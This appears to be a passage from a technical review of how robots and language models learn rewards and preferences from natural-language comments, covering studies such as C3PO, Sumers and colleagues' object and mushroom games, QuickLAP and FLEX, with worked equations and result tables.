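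Plans need a different kind of correction, because a robot may be able to perform every step and still get stuck between them. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robots from 500 states in which they had stalled. Telling the robots the next step, such as turning on a particular burner, made them 4.6 times as likely to complete that step as repeating the instruction for the whole task. In a smaller set of those states, rewording that instruction made little difference.

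These sentences are commands, and a vision-language model can supply them by choosing from a prepared list. Tao and colleagues also used the resulting successes as training data, replacing each command with the original task. This training raised the policy's average success rate without a coach on 18 long tasks from 47.4 to 59.3 per cent. Training on the policy's own unaided successes raised it to 51.9 per cent. Since the commands had been replaced, the policy learned from the successful behaviour and not from the coach's wording.

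Other systems store the correction itself. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the robot's control program and revises it when the user objects. "The grasp was too high, try picking it up from the rim" is first a command to change the current program. The system also turns it into a rule and loads that rule before writing any later program, so the correction continues to serve as feedback. Six people taught a robot to stand a cup on a table and then a box on a shelf. On the box task, the robot needed 4.67 corrections per trial without stored rules and 0.83 with the rules from the cup task. However, the study was small and the tasks were similar.

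In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make users' comments more abstract. If a user says that the robot hit the table while moving, the model may also store a general rule about keeping a safe height above the table, which the robot can retrieve during any task. Twenty people supplied 224 comments on 20 simulated tasks. The model then merged related comments and removed those that conflicted with code that had worked.

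On five new simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the merged comments and 42 per cent with the unmerged ones, partly because the unmerged collection returned irrelevant comments. On a real arm, where people could give further corrections, the success rates were closer, at 88 and 84 per cent, but merging still reduced the average number of corrections from 2.2 to 1.52.

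### Where a comment stops applying

Retrieving irrelevant comments is one form of a wider problem, which is deciding where feedback applies. If a user tells a chatbot to be less formal in emails, the next email should change, but a legal letter should not. The user has probably not said whether the feedback applies to an email to a judge.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call the application of feedback in the wrong places overgeneralisation. Their method, C3PO, starts with one sentence of feedback and has GPT-4 write prompts to which it should and should not apply. In one example, the user wants only code, with no explanation, in answer to specific Python coding questions. The method uses three kinds of prompt:

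| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Follow the comment |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before, despite the resemblance |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing dataset. The original model $\pi_0$ answers all of them. For each in-scope prompt $x$, it also revises its original answer $y^-$ to follow the comment, producing $y^+$. The program treats $y^+$ as the preferred answer, so nobody has to compare the two by hand. The new model $\pi_\theta$ then trains on

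$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}})$$

where the numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model:

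$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each return replaced by how much more probable the new model has made that answer. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the revised answer becomes twice as probable and the original half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.22. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) terms are $-\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the original model's answer, so they penalise the new model for moving away from its old answers on the other prompts.

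Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small language model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The in-scope score reaches 1 if the new answers follow the comment much better than the old ones did. The unwanted-change score measures how much the answers changed, in the respect the comment was about, where they should have stayed the same. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the unwanted-change score.

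| Method | In-scope score (higher is better) | Unwanted change (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus old answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
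| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

C3PO has the best overall score because it removes most of the unwanted change while making in-scope behaviour only moderately worse. The paper's abstract reports a 30 per cent reduction in overgeneralisation, but a fall from 0.503 to 0.150 is about 70 per cent in relative terms. Combining feedback also looked feasible, although Stephan and colleagues tried only ten pairs of comments. When they added together the weight changes from training on each comment separately, the model followed both about as well as before.

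This is an early result, and it depends heavily on GPT-4, which wrote the prompts for each comment and judged most of the answers. The scores therefore measure how well the new model matches GPT-4's interpretation of the comment's scope, which may differ from what the person who wrote it meant. Many of the comments are standing rules that a user could give before seeing any answer, so they would often count as instructions.

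### Scope in assistants that remember

By 2026, assistants increasingly remembered users' preferences between conversations, so misjudging the scope of a preference could cause repeated errors. *PersEvalBench* (2026) distinguishes several types of error. In one, an assistant applies a real but unrelated preference, recommending the "original" branch of a restaurant because the user avoids tribute bands. In another, it gives a mild preference too much weight. For example, a user once said that she would rather see female practitioners "if possible", and the assistant makes this the main criterion in an urgent search for a dermatologist.

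Stephan and colleagues dealt with scope by giving the model examples of where a comment applies. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found that models can often tell this already. On one benchmark, the language model Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99 per cent of the stored preferences it should have ignored when it was asked only whether each one applied. When it was asked to write the answer, those same preferences strongly affected the text, scoring 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a separate test with another model, a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference.

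Jang and colleagues traced the problem to a decision score, the log-probability of the label "Apply" minus that of "Suppress". Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer pushed the scores towards "Apply", even before it wrote anything. The scores still separated relevant from irrelevant preferences about as well as before, so the threshold was wrong but the information was intact. Subtracting one fixed number from every score reduced the leakage and kept most of the correct uses. This is easier than retraining, but it applies to preferences that the model receives as text. The finding doesn't show that feedback trained into the weights would have the same fault.

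Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference too narrowly. An owner who objects to the robot charging in the kitchen while he cooks would presumably also object to it charging beside his desk during a phone call. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models extend a preference to a new situation where the same reason holds, and they did worse there than on the original preference. Reminding them about preferences helped several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Jang and colleagues' correction could make this mistake more common, because it makes a model less ready to apply any preference.

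## How can a learner infer a reward function from free-form comments?

An assistant that applies a preference too widely or too narrowly has misjudged what its user values. Sumers and colleagues built learners that keep a numerical estimate of how much the teacher values each feature and revise it after every comment, whatever form the comment takes.

They tested the idea in their game of collecting objects from the corners of the screen. There are nine kinds of object: circles, squares and triangles, each in pink, blue or yellow. Colour determines whether an object is good or bad, and shape determines how good or bad it is. In one version, a pink square is worth 8 to 10 points and a pink triangle 1 to 3. Only the teacher can see these values, so the learner has to estimate nine weights, one for each kind of object, which form the $w$ in the reward function $w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$.

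### From a comment to an equation

The learner turns each comment into a sentiment $\zeta$, a number for how favourable the comment is, and a list of target features $f$, which records what the comment is about. It then assumes that

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2)$$

which means that the sentiment equals the worth of the target features plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Finding the weights that best explain a series of comments is then a regression problem.

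A standard program for social-media text, VADER, rates the sentiment from −1 to 1, and the learner multiplies the rating by 30. Finding $f$ is harder, because "good" could refer to almost anything. Sumers and colleagues took three forms of feedback from research on human teaching and gave each its own rule:

| Form | Example from the game | What $f$ contains | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | the objects the learner has just collected | +17 |
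| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | the objects in the corner it should have gone to | +17 |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | the kind of object named | +13 |

A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances, identifies the form of each comment. The program then uses lists of synonyms to identify the corner, colour or shape mentioned. Finally, it scales $f$ so that its entries add up to 1. If the top-left corner held three pink squares and two yellow circles, "Top left would have been better" gives 0.6 for pink squares, 0.4 for yellow circles and 0 for everything else.

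### Working through the update

Before it receives any comments, the learner assumes that each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. The standard deviation is therefore 5, which puts about 95 per cent of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values that players saw in practice. The variance of the error, $\sigma^2$, is 1/2.

Bayesian regression adds up precisions, where a precision is 1 divided by a variance. For the comment about light-blue squares, $f$ is 1 for that kind and 0 for the rest, so the comment changes one weight and leaves the other eight as they were. The new precision of that weight is $1/25 + 1/0.5 = 2.04$, so its variance falls from 25 to about 0.49 and the learner becomes much more certain of it. Its new mean is $(13/0.5)/2.04 \approx 12.7$.

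The estimate is higher than 10, the most any object is worth, because the multiplier of 30 is arbitrary. This doesn't matter as long as all the weights are scaled by the same factor, since the learner only has to identify the set of objects with the highest total.

Praise is less informative. Suppose that the learner collects equal numbers of pink squares and yellow circles, so $f$ is 0.5 for each kind, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent". Both means rise to about 16.3, but each variance falls only from 25 to about 13. The learner has a good estimate of the average of the two weights, with a variance of 0.48. The difference between them still has a variance of 50, as it did before the comment, so the learner can't tell whether the squares or the circles earned the praise.

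The two estimates now depend on each other, though. If one weight turns out to be lower than expected, the other must be higher to account for the praise. Suppose the teacher next comments on pink squares with a sentiment of +13. The estimate for pink squares becomes about 13.1. The estimate for yellow circles rises to about 19.3, although the teacher didn't mention them, and its variance drops from 13 to 2.3.

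At the start of each level, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its beliefs and collects whatever is best under those weights. After praise that could have been for squares or circles, it will therefore favour squares on some levels and circles on others, and the teacher's reactions can show which one the teacher meant.

When real comments conflict, the regression can become overconfident, because how much the variance shrinks depends on $f$ and not on $\zeta$. If a teacher gives a comment of +13 about light-blue squares and then one of −13, the mean returns to 0 and the variance falls to about 0.25. The learner becomes very confident that light-blue squares are worth nothing, when it should conclude that it has misunderstood something.

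### What human teachers wrote

Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people complete ten levels each, with one person as the learner and the other as the teacher. The learner had eight seconds per level, enough to reach one corner, and the teacher then had unlimited time to write feedback. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent. Some episodes contained more than one form. These figures are approximate because the classifier that produced them makes some mistakes.

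Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. On the sixth level, where learners did badly, the trend reversed. Imperative feedback was probably rare because, in this game, it is easier to write "pink squares are good" than to spell out the best route through a corner.

Another 148 people then each taught one of three artificial learners. The literal learner follows the rules above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. The third is a small neural network that takes the words of the comment and the objects collected, and predicts the nine weights directly. Sumers and colleagues also ran the same learners on comments that teachers in the first experiment had written to human partners. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over the ten levels:

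| Learner | Replayed comments | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as the human learner, who had an advantage because the game showed both players the score after each level. The neural network and the literal learner performed about equally well with live teachers. Live teaching had no significant advantage overall, but its benefit grew from level to level, as one would expect if teachers adapt their comments to what the learner has just done.

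In a further test, each learner received comments of only one form, drawn from all the teachers, and then played 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with imperatives. This ranking is consistent with the arithmetic, because a description usually assigns all of $f$ to the features that matter, while praise spreads it over whatever the learner collected.

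### What people leave unsaid

The pragmatic learner's two assumptions come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation say no more than they need to and stay relevant. Teachers often typed only "pink circles" or "top left". VADER finds no sentiment in such phrases, so the literal learner learns nothing from them. The pragmatic learner assumes the teacher is referring to something good and sets the sentiment to +15.

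The pragmatic learner also assumes that a teacher mentions the features that matter. After each update, it makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the comment did not concern, which gradually lowers those features' weights. If the teacher keeps talking about pink squares, the learner comes to avoid blue triangles. The two assumptions together helped most with descriptive feedback, where the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner scored 40.6.

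The assumption about unmentioned features seems wrong for complaints. A teacher who writes "I think Yellow is bad" has probably singled out yellow because the other colours are better, yet the rule lowers the estimated rewards of the other colours too. This may have had little effect in this game because negative descriptions were rare.

That rarity did harm the neural network, which misinterpreted negative descriptions. It had learned to connect colour and shape words directly to weights, and to apply praise and criticism to the objects the learner had just collected. To interpret "yellow is bad", it had to combine the two and apply the criticism to the named colour instead of the collected objects. Sumers and colleagues trained the network on only 388 episodes, plus variants made by swapping colours and shapes, and they suggest that more data would help.

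### Comments as choices

The rules for $f$ are specific to three forms of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general account that covers comments, demonstrations, pushes and even the off switch. They treat each as a choice that the person made from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates every option into robot behaviour, since a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence. The person is then likely to choose options that lead to high reward:

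$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\big)}$$

A larger $\beta$ describes a person who more reliably chooses high-reward options. If the options are two trajectories and $\beta$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For language, the options are the things the person might have said, and $\psi$ maps each sentence to a uniform distribution over the trajectories that fit it.

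The alternatives matter because the robot can learn from what the person didn't say. Suppose the charging robot can plug in in the living room, the study or the kitchen, or stay where it is, and its owner says "Not the kitchen". Staying put would be consistent with that comment, but an owner who wanted that could have said "Stay where you are", so the owner probably wants the robot to charge in the living room or the study.

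One hypothesis is that the owner wants the robot charged outside the kitchen, which gives a reward of 1 for the living room and the study and 0 otherwise. The other is that the owner wants it to stay put, which gives 1 for staying put and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 3$ and only those two sentences available, an owner who wants the robot charged says "Not the kitchen" 88 per cent of the time, and an owner who wants it to stay put says it 12 per cent of the time. If the robot began by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, then after hearing "Not the kitchen" it gives 88 per cent to the first.

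The calculation depends on the set of options, which nobody observes. If the owner could also have said "Go to the living room", it gives 69 per cent, because an owner who wanted the robot charged would often have said that instead. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can make the inferred reward worse.

Studies of human teachers show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore take praise as evidence that the behaviour was better than the teacher expected, and punishment as evidence that it was worse. Sumers and colleagues' learner instead treats "Keep it up excellent" as an absolute statement about the objects collected, so it would overestimate their value if the teacher was only relieved that a beginner had avoided the worst corner.

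The form of feedback can be informative too. A person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or talk to it, which suggests that the situation was urgent. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a meta-choice. Similarly, if a teacher in the object game switches from description to praise, the learner could infer that its estimates are now roughly right.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* applies the idea of unspoken alternatives. The learner represents trajectories and comments, such as "move farther from the stove", as vectors in the same space, so it can estimate the improved behaviour by adding a comment to the trajectory the person saw. It then samples other comments the person could have made, adds each to the same trajectory, and trains the reward function to prefer the requested improvement over each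 alternative, which gives several comparisons from one comment.

### Requests that reveal preferences

People also reveal preferences when they are only trying to get something done. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied a flight-booking game with two players. The user has hidden preferences about features such as airline, price and stops, and describes the flight they want from a set of three. The assistant books flights and tries to learn the preferences well enough to choose without asking. If the assistant chooses wrongly, the user has to describe the right flight.

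Suppose the user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. A learner that looks only at the flight can't tell whether the user likes JetBlue or high prices. But the user could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't. Lin and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence:

$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

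Here $P_{\text{action}}$ is the chance that someone with preferences $w$ would use the words $u$ to point to the best flight available, and $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the chance that the same person would use $u$ to describe their preferences. The parameter $\alpha$, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, sets how much the speaker cares about the current booking compared with later ones.

Suppose a user who likes JetBlue and a user who likes expensive flights would both want the same flight, so $P_{\text{action}}$ is 0.5 for each. Let $P_{\text{reward}}$ be 0.8 for the first user and 0.1 for the second. A learner that starts undecided between the two and uses only the action stays at 50 per cent. If it uses only the description, it puts the probability that the user likes JetBlue at 89 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in the paper's experiments, that probability is 68 per cent.

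Paid volunteers played 813 games and produced 2,568 utterances. The researchers tested the learners on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, measuring how often each learner could use the preferences it had inferred to pick the right flight from new sets of three. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The action-only learner was right 52.8 per cent of the time, the description-only learner 57.8 per cent and the combined learner 59.1 per cent.

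Most of the gain therefore came from treating the words as a description of preferences. The chosen flights became more useful as a game went on, because people kept mentioning the same few features, while each new flight gave information about all eight. A learner that picked the better of the two sources for each utterance would have reached 62.9 per cent, so the fixed mixture did not make full use of them.

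Many of these utterances are instructions by the tests given earlier, since the user speaks to get a particular flight. But the learner treats them like feedback, as evidence about preferences that will still hold after the booking.

### Language models as interpreters

Sumers and colleagues needed synonym lists and a classifier trained for one game, but a large language model can interpret ordinary speech without special training. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one to interpret what people say while they physically correct a simulated car or a robot arm. A driver might turn the wheel to avoid a traffic cone, which also takes the car out of its lane and towards a puddle. The learner can't tell from the turn alone which of these the driver intended.

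When the driver also says "Stay away from cones", the language model returns three things for each feature: whether the comment concerns it, how far its weight $w_i$ should move, and how confident the model is. A Bayesian update combines them with the correction:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,d_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

In this formula, $d_i$ is how much the physical correction changed feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the shift that the language model proposes. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident. The term $\Lambda_i$ is small for features the comment is about and large for the others, which holds them in place.

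Suppose the feature is distance from cones, with $d_i = 1$, $\mu_i = 2$ and $\Lambda_i = 1$. If the driver's words are clear and $\sigma_i^2$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 1.9, almost entirely because of the words. If the driver only shouts "Stay away!" and $\sigma_i^2$ is 9, the weight rises by 1.1, mostly because of the steering. For a feature the comment isn't about, with $\Lambda_i = 100$, $\mu_i = 0$ and the same vague words, the weight rises by only 0.01.

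This removes the fixed error variance that made Sumers and colleagues' learner treat clear and unclear comments as equally reliable. It also changes what a comment measures. In the object game, sentiment measures a weight directly, so repeating a comment barely moves the estimate. In QuickLAP, a comment measures the gap between the robot's current weights and the person's, so repeating "Stay away from cones" moves the weight again. That makes sense if the car is still driving too close to them.

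In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights averaged 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with steering corrections alone, although QuickLAP's error varied a lot with how the comments were phrased. In the simulations, a version that updated only from the language model's output did about as well as the full method. The simulated comments corresponded closely to the features, which made them easier to learn from.

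Fifteen non-experts taught the car with a steering wheel and their own words, and the full QuickLAP method made significantly smaller errors than either its language-only version or steering alone. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which names an action rather than a feature. Sumers and colleagues would class this as imperative and look up the features of the right lane. QuickLAP gives such a remark less weight and the steering more.

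QuickLAP still worked when one participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and when another mispronounced "cone" as "coin". Abi Nader and colleagues point out that the method depends on the language model's confidence being reasonably accurate, and they did not test what happens when it isn't.

### Saying why

The praise in the object game and the turn of the wheel are both ambiguous, because the learner can't tell which feature prompted them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in comparisons by asking for a reason. In its example, a person teaching a robot arm to fetch a box for toys always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model could fit every choice by rewarding red, and would then score a small red box above a large blue one.

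If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", a language model converts the reason into a vector $v$. The program splits the vector for each trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$, into a part that points along $v$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

Suppose the vectors have two entries, size and redness, and the preferred trajectory exceeds the other by 1 on both. With $v = (1, 0)$ for size, the part of this difference along $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 1)$. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the two trajectories' remainders to receive equal reward, so redness can't account for the preference. The looser version only requires the stated reason to matter more than the rest, which suits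 people who have several reasons and give one.

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on data that tied colour to size, then swapped the colours. After the swap, models trained with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines. The reasons also transferred to new tasks, because "avoids collisions" has the same vector in every task, and policies for those tasks performed up to twice as well without any new comparisons. The method assumes the stated reason is the real one, but people are sometimes wrong about why they prefer something.

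*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to judge, from a demonstration and an instruction, which parts of the situation are irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward model for reacting to those parts. This is a more careful approach than the pragmatic learner's, which marks down everything the teacher leaves out, but it applies to language that accompanies demonstrations and not to comments on the robot's own behaviour.

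### When the list of features is wrong

The weight-based learners above can only adjust the weights of features that someone has already listed. If a robot's features are rooms and distances, an owner who says "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook" can't teach it that cooking matters.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses comments to change the list of features. In its main example, a robot carries coffee across a table and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model (GPT-4o) first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new feature, distance from the laptop. It infers the user's broader intention and extends the feature to other electronics, such as a phone. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot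 estimates the feature weights separately, from demonstrations.

The rewards learned by the full method, FLEX, averaged at least 0.91 across seven simple navigation scenarios, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. A method that could only add features fell to 0.59 when the task required it to broaden an existing one. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list at once gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99, so FLEX's separate steps made the results much more consistent.

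Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated robot arm over five rounds while the objects on the table changed. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than methods that could only add or only remove features. The researchers had told them which preference to teach, so the study did not test the participants' own preferences.

Unlike QuickLAP, FLEX ignores what a comment such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies about how much a feature matters. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to guess which features belong together, so it handles widely shared preferences well but fails on unusual ones. For example, an owner who minds crumbs near a paper notebook but not near a laptop might have trouble conveying that preference.

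### Preferences without weights

Some recent systems store preferences as sentences instead of numerical weights. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model propose possible goals from a conversation, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. The agent acts on the ranking. In three test settings, behaviour matched users' preferences better when the agent kept this list than when it relied on the conversation alone. A user can also spot mistakes more easily by reading the list.

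*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) has a language model turn conversations into written rules. It targets requests that several actions would satisfy, where only an unstated preference makes one of them best. "Put the mug away" might be one if both the cupboard and the drying rack have room. Like Sumers and colleagues' regression, the method assumes that preferences stay the same while the agent is in use. That assumption would fail if the user moved house or took up baking.

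Evidence is mixed on how well language models do this unaided. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that they can generally uncover a hidden preference through conversation, but that success varied considerably with the task. GPT-4o played the users and judged the results, so the test may be easier than talking to real people. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, the reminder helped several models score higher on new situations than they had on the original ones without it, but the GPT-5 models still scored below that baseline.

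## When is it better to instruct, and when to describe?

A person can instruct an agent by naming an action ("take that one") or describe what makes an action good ("the spotted ones are good"). *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two and finds that the better choice depends on how many decisions the agent will then make alone. The paper calls this number the horizon, $H$, and uses it as a measure of the agent's autonomy.

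The setting is a game about foraging for mushrooms. A tourist arrives at a patch with three mushrooms and picks one. There are nine kinds of mushroom, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A guide knows these values, the tourist doesn't, and the guide may say one thing before the tourist picks. Researchers call a one-step choice like this a contextual bandit. The tourist doesn't need to plan, because one pick has no effect on the next patch.

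The instruction "Take the spotted red mushroom" gives the tourist part of a policy, which applies only where that mushroom grows. The description "Spotted is +1" gives the tourist part of the reward function.

The guide speaks before the tourist acts, so neither sentence is feedback by the four tests given earlier. The paper compares two kinds of language used before an action, but much of its reasoning also applies to comments made afterwards.

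### What a sentence is worth

Sumers and colleagues assume that a helpful guide chooses the sentence $u$ that earns the tourist the most:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

The present value is what the tourist can expect to earn in the current patch after hearing $u$. The future value is the same quantity averaged over all the patches they might visit later. When $H = 1$, only the present value counts, and as $H$ grows, the future value dominates.

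In an invented example, an instruction is worth 2.0 now and 0.2 in a later patch, while a description is worth 1.5 now and 1.0 later.

| Horizon | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| $H = 1$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| $H = 2$ | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| $H = 4$ | 0.65 | 1.13 |

The instruction wins only if the tourist visits a single patch.

Instructions do much worse than descriptions in the mushroom game because they apply in fewer patches. The best possible instruction is to take the spotted green mushroom, which is worth 3 but grows in only a third of patches. In the others, the tourist picks at random and loses a little on average, so the instruction is worth an average of 0.75 in a later patch. The description "Green is +2" is worth about 1.28, because about three quarters of patches have a green mushroom. A tourist who knew every mushroom's value would average 1.75.

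In simulations, when the best mushroom in a guide's patch was red and spotted, the guide pointed to that mushroom at short horizons. At longer horizons it warned against blue, and at the longest it recommended green, although the patch had no green mushrooms. The number of options matters too. With three mushrooms, a guide can often find a description that singles out the best one, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at $H = 1$. With more mushrooms, the advantage of instructions grows, because they can always single out the best one.

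If the guide speaks only after the tourist has picked a bad mushroom, the formula loses its first term, and the remaining future value usually favours a description. This fits the results of Sumers and colleagues' earlier object game, where learners did much better with descriptive comments than with imperative ones. An agent that keeps returning to the same situation, like the charging robot, is an exception.

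### Listening literally and listening for reasons

How much a sentence helps also depends on how the learner interprets it. A literal listener who gets an instruction picks the mushroom the guide named, or one at random if that mushroom isn't there. Given a description, it discards every reward function that contradicts the sentence and assumes the features the guide didn't mention are neutral on average.

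A pragmatic listener also considers why the guide chose this sentence over the others. It assumes that guides tend to say what has high utility, and infers the weights $w$ that would have made the sentence worth saying. To do this, it must assume a horizon, meaning how many patches the guide has in mind. Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom and two blue ones, and the guide says "Take the spotted red mushroom". If the guide cares only about this patch, the listener can conclude little more than that spotted red is worth more than blue. If the guide is preparing the tourist for many patches, the listener should conclude that spotted red is among the best mushrooms anywhere, which is false in this game, where two kinds are worth more.

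Sumers and colleagues' answer is a listener that infers the horizon along with the weights:

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_{H} P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

Here $s$ is the patch and $P(u \mid w, s, H)$ is the probability that a guide with horizon $H$ would say $u$. Guides with short horizons prefer instructions and guides with long horizons prefer descriptions, so the type of sentence is evidence about how far the guide meant it to apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that guides who care about only one patch give instructions 70 per cent of the time and guides who look further ahead give them 25 per cent of the time. If a listener initially considers both kinds of guide equally likely, the probability that the guide meant only this patch is 74 per cent after an instruction and 29 per cent after a description. The listener therefore generalises more from descriptions than from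 instructions.

### What the guides said

To test this, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 sentences. Guides could see one patch and knew that the tourist would then visit zero, one or three others, which nobody could see in advance. They chose their sentences from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Guides never learned what the tourists picked, so they had to judge for themselves what would help.

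The guides favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more, though almost all of them used both. The researchers then gave the sentences to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would choose in later patches. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error for 25 picks and measured its regret, which is the total value it lost over those picks compared with always taking the best mushroom.

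| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes $H = 1$ | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes $H = 4$ | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

One sentence of advice reduced regret by up to 22 per cent. The gain depends on how easy it is to learn alone, and the researchers made that fairly easy. The listener that inferred the horizon slightly outperformed the one that was given it, presumably because people did not follow the theory exactly and a guide's words sometimes showed their intention better than the tourist's itinerary did. The researchers tuned one setting of the pragmatic listeners on these same sentences, which slightly inflates their results, but even the worst setting they tried gave the horizon-inferring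 listener 0.85, ahead of the literal one.

Almost all of the advantage of pragmatic listening came from instructions, where it added 0.42 to the reward in later patches. A pragmatic listener asks why the guide gave an instruction and treats it as evidence about the reward function, which helps when the named mushroom is missing. It can also choose a better mushroom than the one named. More than half of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine, because the best wasn't in the patch. A literal listener kept taking the named mushroom even after its own experience suggested that another was better.

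For descriptions, pragmatic listening reduced the reward by 0.07. The model is built on the assumption that guides say whatever leads to the best picks, true or not, so it does not treat a stated value as reliable. Exaggeration does help in this game, because literal tourists choose with some randomness. Hearing "spotted is +2" makes them pick spotted mushrooms more consistently than hearing the true "spotted is +1", which raises the expected reward in a later patch from about 0.56 to 0.64. People nevertheless almost always gave the true value.

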